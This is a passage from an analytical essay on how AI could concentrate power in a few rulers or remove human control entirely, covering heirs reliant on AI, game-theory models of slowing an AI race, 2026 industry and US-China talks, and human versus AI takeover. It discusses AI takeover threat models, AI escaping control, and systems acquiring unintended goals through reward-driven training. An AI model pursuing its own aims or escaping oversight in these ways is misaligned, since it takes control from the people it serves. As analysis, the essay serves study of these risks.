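How likely persuasion is to end human control depends on how many people have to change their minds. If each ruler has a 5% chance of becoming a convinced successionist, the chance that two independent rulers both do is 0.25%, and the chance that ten all do is negligible. Real rulers would read and watch much the same things, which makes it more likely that they would all be persuaded. Even so, this route to a world without human control would be much more likely if one person held power than if hundreds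 of people made decisions independently. That makes persuasion the most serious challenge to the view that the process ends with rule by a few. It is also the most speculative, because nobody yet knows how persuasive AI could be with someone who can afford any adviser he likes.

### Heirs who never learn to govern

Even a ruler who makes no bargain and resists every fashionable idea will eventually leave office or die. Svolik opens his book with an unprepared heir, Bashar al-Asad, who was training as an eye doctor in London when his elder brother Basil, whom their father had groomed for the presidency, died in a car accident in 1994. Bashar entered a military academy, rose quickly through the ranks and became president in July 2000, with a coalition his father had put together from old comrades, businessmen and party officials. He held on until rebels took Damascus in December 2024, by which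 time he depended heavily on Russia and Iran. His insiders never removed him, so even an unprepared heir can be safe from them if someone has arranged their loyalty.

If AI replaced the officials, the arrangement could last much longer and the heir could be much less prepared. Bashar at least had to learn how to deal with generals. A ruler's daughter who grew up with obedient AI running the state might never need to settle a dispute or read a budget. The systems would do what she ordered, and she could enforce it, but she'd have little idea which orders were worth giving. The same could happen to successors who aren't a ruler's children, such as Anthropic's future trustees.

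A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* thought corrigible AI, which accepts correction from its user, would solve this sort of problem because it extends what the user can do instead of acting as an independent agent. That may be true for the founder of a dynasty. But an heir who has never formed any intentions about taxation or foreign policy gives the AI nothing to extend, so policy would follow the AI's defaults, which would come from its developers or from the founder's old instructions.

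The heir could ask the AI to teach her. The Zurich experiments, in which people with the right to choose searched harder than was profitable, suggest that many heirs would try. But finding a good card, as in those experiments, is easy compared with understanding an economy that AI systems run. This route is the most plausible of the three because it requires no machine with its own aims, no unusual opinions and no decision by anyone to give up power. Its effects would also be the mildest, because the machines would still obey.

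Succession could make the other ways of losing control more likely. Davidson doubted that beliefs would change radically while the same long-lived people stayed in charge, but that protection ends when successors take over. An heir who has learned most of what she knows from AI tutors, and has spent more time with AI companions than with people, may find it natural to let AIs run the state. If a more capable grandson later wanted to govern for himself, he would be ordering the AIs to hand back power, and nobody would have tested in his lifetime whether they would obey.

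## Whether a small group could agree to stop

Most of the ways a few rulers might lose control stem from competition. They would gamble on AI they don't fully trust, or automate more than they would like, because they expected a rival to do the same. Sceptics of gradual disempowerment reply that such rulers could agree to stop.

Davidson argues in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* that Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI companies could agree to prevent their own loss of power. Truthful AI would warn them that it was coming, and Davidson says that preventing it "seems easy" to him. Only a few people would have to agree, and AI could help them coordinate. He thinks they would very likely be in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a model from game theory in which cooperation can last because the same players keep dealing with one another. Governments could also regulate the companies.

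### How repetition can sustain cooperation

Suppose two leaders each decide every year whether to hold back on AI or race ahead. The table shows what one of them gets.

| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 5 | 1 |

In any single year, racing pays more whatever the other leader does. Both therefore race and get 1, though both would have got 3 by holding back. If they expect to face the same choice every year, each can promise to hold back as long as the other does, and to race for ever after a breach. A leader then compares 3 every year with 5 once and 1 every year afterwards. Holding back pays if

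$$\frac{R}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; T + \frac{\delta P}{1-\delta}, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad \delta \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P}.$$

$T$ is the payoff from racing while the other holds back, $R$ is the payoff when both hold back, and $P$ is the payoff when both race. $\delta$ is the weight of next year compared with this year. If $T = 5$, $R = 3$ and $P = 1$, $\delta$ has to be at least 0.5.

Keeping an agreement to stop takes very little patience. Someone with an annual discount factor $\delta$ of 0.9 gives a payoff 50 years away about half a percent of the weight of an immediate one, and still has good reason to hold back. So even a leader tempted by Krueger's bargain of a hundred good years could keep the agreement.

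But $\delta$ also depends on the chance that there will be a next year in which to punish a breach. Suppose there is a 45% chance each year that someone settles the race for good, for example by gaining a lead that nobody can close. For a leader with a patience of 0.9, $\delta$ falls to $0.9 \times 0.55 = 0.495$. Holding back is then worth about 5.94 and cheating about 5.98, so cooperation fails.

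The formula shows that cooperation can last, but not that it will begin. If each leader expects the other to race, racing is still the best choice every year.

### The prize at the end

The example leaves out what happens after someone settles the race, which may matter more than everything before it. If both leaders would get the same payoff afterwards whatever they had done, the threshold wouldn't change. But a leader who cheats probably hopes to win. Suppose that the winner gets a prize worth 100 and that each has an even chance when both hold back. Cheating raises the cheat's chance to 60% if the race ends that year, and after that the chances are even again. The extra 10 points in expected prize are worth

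$$0.9 \times 0.45 \times 10 \approx 4$$

today, twice what the cheat gains from that year's payoff. Cooperation then lasts only if the yearly chance that the race ends is below about 25%, compared with 44% in the simpler example.

Fear of how the race might end could also lead leaders to cooperate. If cheating carried more than about a 17% chance that AI would escape human control and everybody would lose the prize, a leader would do better not to cheat. Truthful AI could help most here, by telling both leaders how large that chance is, but a truthful estimate of 5% would give them a reason to race. Davidson also acknowledges that even superintelligent AI may not be able to foresee where the process leads.

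### Splitting the gains

Krueger gave another reason why the powerful might fail to cooperate. In his comments on Davidson's notes, he wrote that cooperation usually leads to a bargaining problem with no clearly correct way to split the proceeds.

Suppose country A has a 60% chance of winning a race for a prize of 100 and country B has a 40% chance, but racing carries a 20% risk that both lose control of their AI and get nothing. A can expect 48 from racing and B 32, so an agreement would save 20. The table shows three ways to divide the prize that could each seem fair.

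| Rule for dividing the prize | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50 | 50 |
| Shares in proportion to the chance of winning | 60 | 40 |
| Each gets what it expects from racing, plus half of what the agreement saves | 58 | 42 |

Both countries would do better under any of these rules than by racing, but A will favour the second and B the first. Each may hold out for its favourite, expecting the other to give way, and the race continues while they argue. Truthful AI could tell them how much they are losing by the delay, but facts alone can't determine which rule is fair. They might still accept a bad deal rather than none, as countries often do.

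A pause has the same problem, because it leaves everyone where they are. That suits whoever is ahead.

### Checking the other side's AI

An agreement also depends on how soon each side would notice a breach. A leader who cheats secretly gets 5 instead of 3 until the other finds out, so the longer detection takes, the more patient the leaders must be for cooperation to hold. The table uses the simpler example, without the prize, and assumes that leaders can respond as soon as they discover a breach.

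| Time before the other side notices | Lowest yearly $\delta$ at which cooperation lasts | Highest yearly chance that the race ends, if patience is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.25 | 72% |
| 1 year | 0.50 | 44% |
| 2 years | 0.71 | 21% |
| 5 years | 0.87 | 3% |

Good monitoring could therefore make an agreement work even when the race is likely to end soon. Davidson hopes AI will provide that monitoring, but he also explained why it might not in his best case for gradual disempowerment. To verify that another country's AI will keep a promise, an inspecting AI would have to examine all of that AI's training data and code, in case someone had hidden or faked something. The other country would refuse, because the inspector might pass what it learned to its owners. Neither country can trust the other's AI before inspecting it, so neither can let its own be inspected first.

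Countries could make an agreement without trusting each other by giving an AI system the power to punish whoever broke it. Davidson notes that the strongest commitments of this kind would mean giving AI full military power, which people would be wary of doing. Rulers wary enough to keep personal command of their armies would therefore also reject the agreement that would be hardest to break.

### Grudges and vetoes

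People sometimes refuse a deal that would benefit them because they think the other side is wicked or has done something unforgivable. Davidson's examples are the Israeli-Palestinian and Russia-Ukraine conflicts. He adds that stubbornness, ideology and pride make coordination hard today, and that AI wouldn't remove them.

Democracies also need many people to consent to an agreement. The United States Senate has to approve a treaty by a two-thirds majority, so 34 senators can block one that the president has signed. Davidson says such checks and balances make it much harder for the hundreds of powerful people in his scenario to coordinate.

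He answers much of this by arguing that there are few leading states and few big AI companies, and that people would have a strong selfish reason to keep their power. He concedes that coordination may be hard "for all I know", but replies that he expects power to be more concentrated than in his scenario.

Concentration does make agreement easier. Twenty companies form 190 pairs, any of which could fall out, while three companies form only three. But the more Davidson relies on this reply, the closer his conclusion comes to rule by a few. If a dozen people can stop the race, they can also decide what happens to everyone else, and their agreement doesn't require them to give others a say. He seems to have seen this, because he deliberately didn't begin his best case for the thesis by concentrating power in a small elite. He thought it would then be hard to argue that the elite lost power too.

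Failed cooperation could cost every human control only if power stayed divided until it was too late to agree. The sceptics' conclusion is therefore more likely to hold if power concentrates early. But even two rulers can fail to agree, and the leaders of the United States and China, the two who matter most, trust each other less than most company heads do.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

The people Davidson has in mind have already begun to discuss slowing down. In July 2026 senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They were essentially describing a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company feels it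 must race even if all would be better off holding back.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies have to slow how fast they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits, and governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Amodei hoped to gain a year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. The evaluators would address secret cheating, since people inside a company could discover a breach much sooner than outsiders.

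Altman agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, also expressed support. Neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Three days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need a joint slowdown and noted that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat. Trump rejected the idea, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

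The exchange supports Davidson's claim that the group is small enough to talk, since several rivals answered one another within a day. It was less clear what they could legally do next. On 18 September four AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of what customers buy. The claim is unproven, but Loupia's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* (2026) reports that some American competition lawyers also feared that a collective slowdown would be an illegal cartel. Amodei had anticipated this problem and wanted the government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least enable them. The plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for rules, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).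 But the companies' agreement would then depend on the president, who has said no.

The voluntary White House accord later that month set no limit on the pace of development. On 30 November the companies tried again. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, reports that there were still no new laws 11 weeks after Amodei's first essay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed principles for federal legislation. According to Ya Libnan, these include mandatory audits and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a new model to develop the next one. Amodei also suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases.

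The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how much smarter than humans AI may become. They warned that even if AI were perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control." This contradicts Davidson's view that aligned AI would keep the people it serves informed and in charge. Altman and Brockman gave no proof, but they are among the people Davidson expects to remain in control.

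Amodei also announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next major model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company was moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work, in addition to dozens who had already moved. Smaller research projects continued, which would make up for some of the lost time. If the length of tasks AI can handle doubled every four months, a rival that kept going for those six weeks could handle tasks about 27% longer. If it doubled every month, the rival could handle tasks 2.6 times as long. A company can therefore hold back alone now without falling far behind, but that may change if progress speeds up.

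Some observers distrust the companies' motives or strategy. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can absorb the costs of complying and small ones can't. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic is itself racing to superintelligence, which induces others to do the same. Both objections affect whether rivals will trust the offer, since they can't easily tell whether a company that proposes a limit while it is ahead is sincere.

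The companies' leaders recognized the danger without superintelligent advisers, but this has not yet produced a binding agreement. That is still limited evidence against Davidson's premise, because less than three months passed between the two essays and Trump shows no sign of believing that his own power is at risk. The companies also want to slow the improvement of models, but that wouldn't stop people from handing over more work to existing ones.

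### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Amodei's proposal shows how Krueger's bargaining problem arises between countries. He insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he backed restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. China's state-run Global Times, which Alberto quotes, called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. An American may see a pause that keeps the present lead as a safety measure, but a Chinese official has little reason to accept one. Compliance would also be difficult to check, as Amodei conceded, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*.

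American and Chinese teams had discussed AI during trade consultations by 21 September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). On 25 September, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which match closely, though the White House calls AI "super intelligence". Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks were meant to prevent misunderstandings, share ways of testing advanced models and keep human judgement in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

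An incident channel could reduce the danger that one side mistakes a rogue system's actions for an attack by the other. It could also be a step towards monitoring, but neither government agreed in September to slow down or to let the other inspect its models.

In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed global rules that could stifle the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Three days before the meeting, his administration had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips.

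Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that neither side should launch a major military operation without a person involved. He added that the agreement was unrelated to competition over AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. It is the closest the two leaders have come to the kind of deal Davidson expects. But stopping a race would require them to give up something they wanted, and this agreement required little of them because both already had strong reasons to keep those decisions for themselves.

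## How much it matters whether a few humans or none remain in control

The agreement that Bessent described would keep humans in military decisions, but two humans would be enough to satisfy it. If a few leaders kept control and everyone else lost it, someone might call the harm distributional rather than civilisational, because humanity would still direct its own future and most people would merely have too small a share in it. Whether that is right depends on how badly a few people could rule and whether anyone could ever end their rule.

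### Whether rule by a few is an existential catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or to "permanently and drastically destroy" its potential for desirable development (quoted in Bales). An existential catastrophe is the event itself, which the philosopher Toby Ord defines more briefly in *The Precipice* (2020) as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

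Neither definition depends on who is in control. One of Bostrom's categories is flawed realisation, in which a civilisation reaches the height of its technology in an irredeemably bad way, and his early examples of existential risks included a repressive world government. Ord counts dystopias that people can never escape as existential catastrophes, including ones that a small group forces on everyone else. Rule by a few can therefore be an existential catastrophe, but only if it is permanent and the loss is drastic. A world dictatorship that collapsed after 200 years would be terrible but would not meet the definition.

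It is harder to say how much humanity would lose. 80,000 Hours, which ranks extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems, cites the Khmer Rouge, who murdered about a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. Even kind rulers might waste much of the future, because they would impose a narrow set of values and might never question them. If the Romans had made their moral views permanent, slavery might still be legal everywhere. 80,000 Hours admits that these arguments feel "more brittle" than the intuition that handing the future to a handful of people is wrong.

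A mild dictatorship may or may not qualify, depending on the definition. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks whether the term should refer to a loss of potential or a loss of expected value, which is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose that the future is worth 60 on some scale until a dictator takes over the world. There is a 5% chance that he later restores self-government, and otherwise the future is worth only 10. Its expected value falls to

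$$0.05 \times 60 + 0.95 \times 10 = 12.5,$$

a loss of 79%. By that measure the catastrophe happens on the day he takes power. But humanity still has some chance of reaching its full potential, so someone who defines catastrophe by lost potential could say that it hasn't happened yet.

Both definitions also treat humanity as a single whole. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, criticises Bostrom for leaving out genocide, whose perpetrators try to change humanity permanently by removing some ways of being human. A ruler who killed one people and let the others prosper would leave most of the species' potential intact, but it would be strange to call the killing a problem of distribution.

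The word "distributional" suits a loss of income but not a permanent loss of power. A later government can make up for lost income by taxing the rich and paying the poor, but people who had permanently lost power would have no means of getting anything redistributed.

### Whether anyone could undo it

No regime has lasted for ever. Rulers die and their heirs mismanage the state, or insiders remove them, as happened to most of the dictators in Svolik's data who lost power by force. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and lock-in*, argue that AI as capable as humans at every task could change this. They think it would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. In the version that Forethought published in 2023, the argument runs roughly as follows:

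1. A ruler could store his values in a digital mind that can say what he would have wanted in situations he never foresaw. Error-correcting software and copies in many places would protect it from damage.
2. AI systems could replace the officials who now bend their orders. If their values drifted over time, the institution could start up a fresh copy of the original and ask it to judge, or let many copies vote.
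3. An institution that dominated the world's economy and armies could watch everyone closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power. It could also stop them from settling other parts of space.

Finnveden and his co-authors claim only that lock-in is feasible, and they acknowledge that hardly anyone might want an institution whose goals they couldn't change later. The second step requires people to have solved alignment, and the third assumes that most of the world's great powers set up the institution together or that it already dominates them. Lock-in needn't be bad, since the same methods could protect a democracy.

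The table compares the ways in which past regimes have ended with what might happen after AI has taken over most work.

| What could end the regime | If a few humans rule through obedient AI | If AI with its own aims is in control |
|---|---|---|
| Death of the ruler | Ends one person's rule, unless medicine postpones it or AI keeps enforcing the ruler's wishes | Copies of an AI system don't have to die |
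| Quarrels at the top | Likely while several people share power, but outsiders gain only if one side needs them | Possible, but neither side need want humans back in charge |
| Uprising | Very hard once machines do the work and the policing | Equally hard, and impossible if nobody survives |
| Foreign power | Possible while an independent state exists | Possible while humans still run such a state |
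| Change of mind | The ruler or an heir could decide to share power | The AI would have to come to value human control |

Power is more likely to be returned if a few humans rule than if AI does, especially because human rulers die and can change their minds, but AI could remove most of these chances. Suppose there is a 1% chance each decade that the rulers give power back. The probability that they do so within a thousand years would then be about 63%. If lock-in reduced the chance to 0.01% a decade, that probability would fall to about 1%, which is hardly better than under AI that will never give power back.

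A commenter on Davidson's note *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* preferred a takeover by Stalin to one by "Clippy", an imaginary AI that turns everything into paperclips, because Stalin had to sleep, wanted other people's approval and would eventually die, and his descendants might have wanted things to go well for everyone. Someone replied that a human with powerful AI might no longer need sleep, might become immortal and could have superhuman protection from assassins. If so, rule by a few is easiest to undo early, while the rulers are still mortal and need other people.

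### Davidson's case that a human ruler could be worse

Davidson thinks that some humans would probably stay in control, but he doesn't think this is always good. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) compares a person who uses AI to take over the world with an AI system that takes it over for itself. He calls the note rough, but leans towards thinking that the AI would do less harm.

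Davidson first compares the average AI system with the average person. Evolution rewarded people for being selfish whenever they could get away with it, and ordinary life still does so fairly often. Developers reward AI systems for being helpful and honest, and can watch them much more closely than anyone can watch a child. Davidson thinks today's models already live up to human moral standards better than most humans do.

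Average values may not matter much, however, because most people and perhaps most AI systems would never seize the world. Suppose we could score the values of humans and AI systems, with higher scores for better values, and that the scores follow bell curves. Humans average 50, with a standard deviation of 10. AI systems average 60, with a standard deviation of 30 because nobody knows what their values will be. If only those who score below 30 would seize power, the AI systems that did so would average about 14 and the humans about 26, even though AI systems score higher overall.

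Davidson graphs this effect with his own curves, then argues that it overstates the danger from AI. Whether someone seizes power depends mostly on their respect for the law and for other people's freedom, and only partly on their long-run goals. Training might fail to give an AI system that respect but still make it care about human welfare. Davidson also expects a human who takes over to be far from average, with "dark triad" traits (narcissism, manipulativeness and callousness). Such a person might harm people out of revenge or sadism, whereas developers have no reason to train sadism into AI.

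Davidson also gives reasons why rule by a human might be better than rule by AI. A dictator whose position is secure has less to gain from mistreating people, so he might behave better than he did while gaining power. Future AI systems may get most of their training on automated tasks that reward productivity rather than kindness, and might fill the future with work that nobody values. Davidson counts greater competence in favour of AI, because a foolish ruler could make enormous mistakes, but a human ruler who followed AI advice would avoid them too.

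Many comments on the copy of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* posted to LessWrong, an online forum, challenged Davidson's optimism about AI's values. One commenter pointed to systems that learned something other than what their developers intended, such as one that learned to recognise rulers instead of tumours. AI systems that practise on more complex tasks might acquire goals that people can't recognise. Another commenter thought Davidson's view held for models trained mostly on human text, but expected developers to rely more on rewarding results, which would make values much harder to control. The Hugging Face attack gives this some support, since scoring seems to have driven the agents.

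This comparison fits a coup much better than gradual disempowerment. If nobody seizes power, the few in control would be whoever owned the right shares or held the right office when everyone else lost influence, and they needn't be unusually cruel. AI systems that gained influence gradually wouldn't have chosen to rebel either. Competition would select whatever grows fastest. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that he expects the default outcome to be "locust-like beings that just like growth for growth's sake". So in a gradual process, Davidson's strongest point against human rulers mostly no longer applies, but his worry about AI trained only for productivity remains.

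### Whether rulers would keep everyone else alive

The commenter who brought up the rulers and tumours also argued that AI is far more likely than people are to cause human extinction, because hardly any competent person wants extinction. A second commenter replied that nobody has ever had enough power to show what people would do with it. Hitler needed other people's cooperation, this commenter said, but he might have killed more than 95% of humanity if he could have replaced anyone on Earth with something he preferred. The second commenter thought this would hardly differ morally from extinction, since the survivors would have no power.

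The commenter who feared extinction thought the two outcomes were extremely different, because survivors might one day live under a better regime. The commenter also argued that most human desires beyond physical needs involve other people, and that all rulers want a response from human beings, whether love or cowering. The critic answered that AI could be funnier, friendlier and more attractive than any human, so an uncaring dictator might prefer its company. Nobody has good evidence about how far people with absolute power would accept such a substitute. But a ruler needs only some other people to satisfy these desires, so the desires can't guarantee that all eight billion people would survive.

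Keeping everyone alive would take very little of a much larger economy. World output is roughly \$110 trillion a year, and paying each of eight billion people \$10,000 would use about 73% of it. If the economy were a thousand times larger, the same payments would use about 0.07%. But if the economy then stopped growing and the population doubled every 25 years, there would be about a thousand times as many people after 250 years, and the payments would again use about three quarters of output. Duvenaud therefore expects any guaranteed income to come with limits on how many children people can have.

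Duvenaud accepts that keeping people alive would be cheap, but he fears that whoever is in charge would come to prefer giving people's land to virtual beings. He compares this to property taxes, which people already defend because they push older owners out of houses that younger families could use. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, objected that humans would surely have secured a permanent share of the Earth by then, and that AI could find nearly all the resources it wanted in space. Duvenaud asked who humans would make such a deal with. He gave the example of a city beside a jungle, where a single government could decide to protect the forest and its monkeys, but if thousands of landowners each build a little further out, the forest disappears without anyone deciding to destroy it.

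For ordinary people, whether the rulers are human may matter less than whether the rulers need them. Duvenaud told Wiblin that he wouldn't be very scared of a government of machines if humans were still indispensable in some important roles, and that he would be much more scared of a human government that could do without them. Even his worst historical case is a government that still needed workers. A few united rulers might protect the majority better than hundreds of competing ones, because they could be generous without falling behind, but the majority's survival would then depend on what a few people happened to want.

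### Whether a peaceful handover would be a loss

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, doubts that losing human dominance would be bad if it happened peacefully. In comments on Kulveit and colleagues' announcement of their paper, he compared humans to the aristocrats of the Industrial Revolution, who lost relative power as a class but didn't have to become worse off individually, while most other people gained. He also argued that AI systems may have interests that deserve respect, and saw no good reason to give human welfare absolute priority over theirs.

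Someone asked what people could offer AI in trade if machines did everything better. Barnett answered that people would still own land and investments and could live on them, much as retired people live on their savings. Barnett added that laws would protect people, just as they protect each of us from the rest of society, which could easily overpower any one person. The questioner replied that chimpanzees could never have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their forests, and that AI would probably earn higher returns and end up owning all the capital.

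Barnett's comparison with the law shows that the weak can be safe among the strong. But the law protects weak people today partly because the strong need one another to obey it, and they enforce it among people of roughly similar abilities. His view is most convincing where AI systems are conscious, have interests and have good reasons to keep the law that protects humans. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales also notes that it matters who loses control, since a cruel dictator losing power isn't the same as a democracy losing it.

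Duvenaud thinks it would be an odd coincidence if the best possible future required existing people to die or have a terrible time. If people stay in charge and decide that AI successors would create something wonderful, they can still choose that. Wiblin suggested that humans might keep control and permanently mistreat AI systems that can suffer. Duvenaud answered that AI civilisations could equally mistreat their own AI systems. That is a fair reply to anyone who trusts competition to produce kindness, but it doesn't excuse mistreatment by humans. If AI can suffer, permanent rule by a few indifferent people could be worse than a handover to AI systems that cared about both humans and AIs.

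### Measures that help against one danger and not the other

The strongest version of the reduction argument holds that every convincing story ends in misaligned AI or rule by a few. Someone who accepts it still has to choose what to do. The table compares four measures.

| Measure | Effect on rule by a few | Effect on the danger that no human is in control |
|---|---|---|
| AI that obeys its owner | Worsens it, because the owner no longer needs people who could refuse | Reduces it, because the AI doesn't pursue aims of its own |
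| AI that represents every citizen | Reduces it, if citizens' AI is nearly as good as their rulers' | Reduces it if the AI is aligned to each user; otherwise it spreads misaligned AI everywhere |
| Human soldiers and officials kept in post | Reduces it, because some of them may refuse orders, though they could also stage a coup | Reduces it at home, but a slower state may lose to one that automates |
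| Ownership stakes for everyone | Reduces it if the stakes come with votes, and may strengthen officials if the state manages them | Does little, because scattered owners rarely supervise what they own |

Preventing AI from taking control and preventing a few people from seizing power conflict most sharply when AI is obedient. 80,000 Hours notes that people who want power might hesitate to use AI that could turn on them. Better alignment would remove both the danger and their reason to hesitate. Preventing a few people from gaining power could also make losing control to AI more likely, because a single dominant developer would have no competitors and so could be careful. However, the struggle to become that developer might make everyone more reckless.

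Some invented figures show how the choice depends on the moral comparison. Suppose there is a 20% chance that no human ends up in control and a 20% chance of permanent rule by a few. Developers then learn to make AI reliably obey its owner, which cuts the chance that no human is in control to 5% but raises the chance of rule by a few to 40%. One or the other is now more likely than before, at 45% instead of 40%. If losing all human control is $r$ times as bad as rule by a few, the change is worthwhile only if

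$$15r > 20, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad r > 1.33.$$

Someone who thinks that losing all human control means extinction will readily accept the bargain, while someone who leans towards Davidson's view of takeovers would put $r$ below 1 and reject it.

Neither of them has to accept obedient AI without other safeguards. Developers could train it to obey its owner in most things but refuse to help with a coup, which would lower the 40%. Audits could look for secret loyalties to a person as well as for aims nobody intended. But each safeguard gives somebody else power. If AI refuses illegal orders, whoever makes the laws gains control over it, and if auditors can inspect every model, the people who appoint them gain power. Giving every citizen capable AI spreads power most widely, but a treaty to stop a race would then need the consent of more people, any of whom might prefer to hand control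 to AI.
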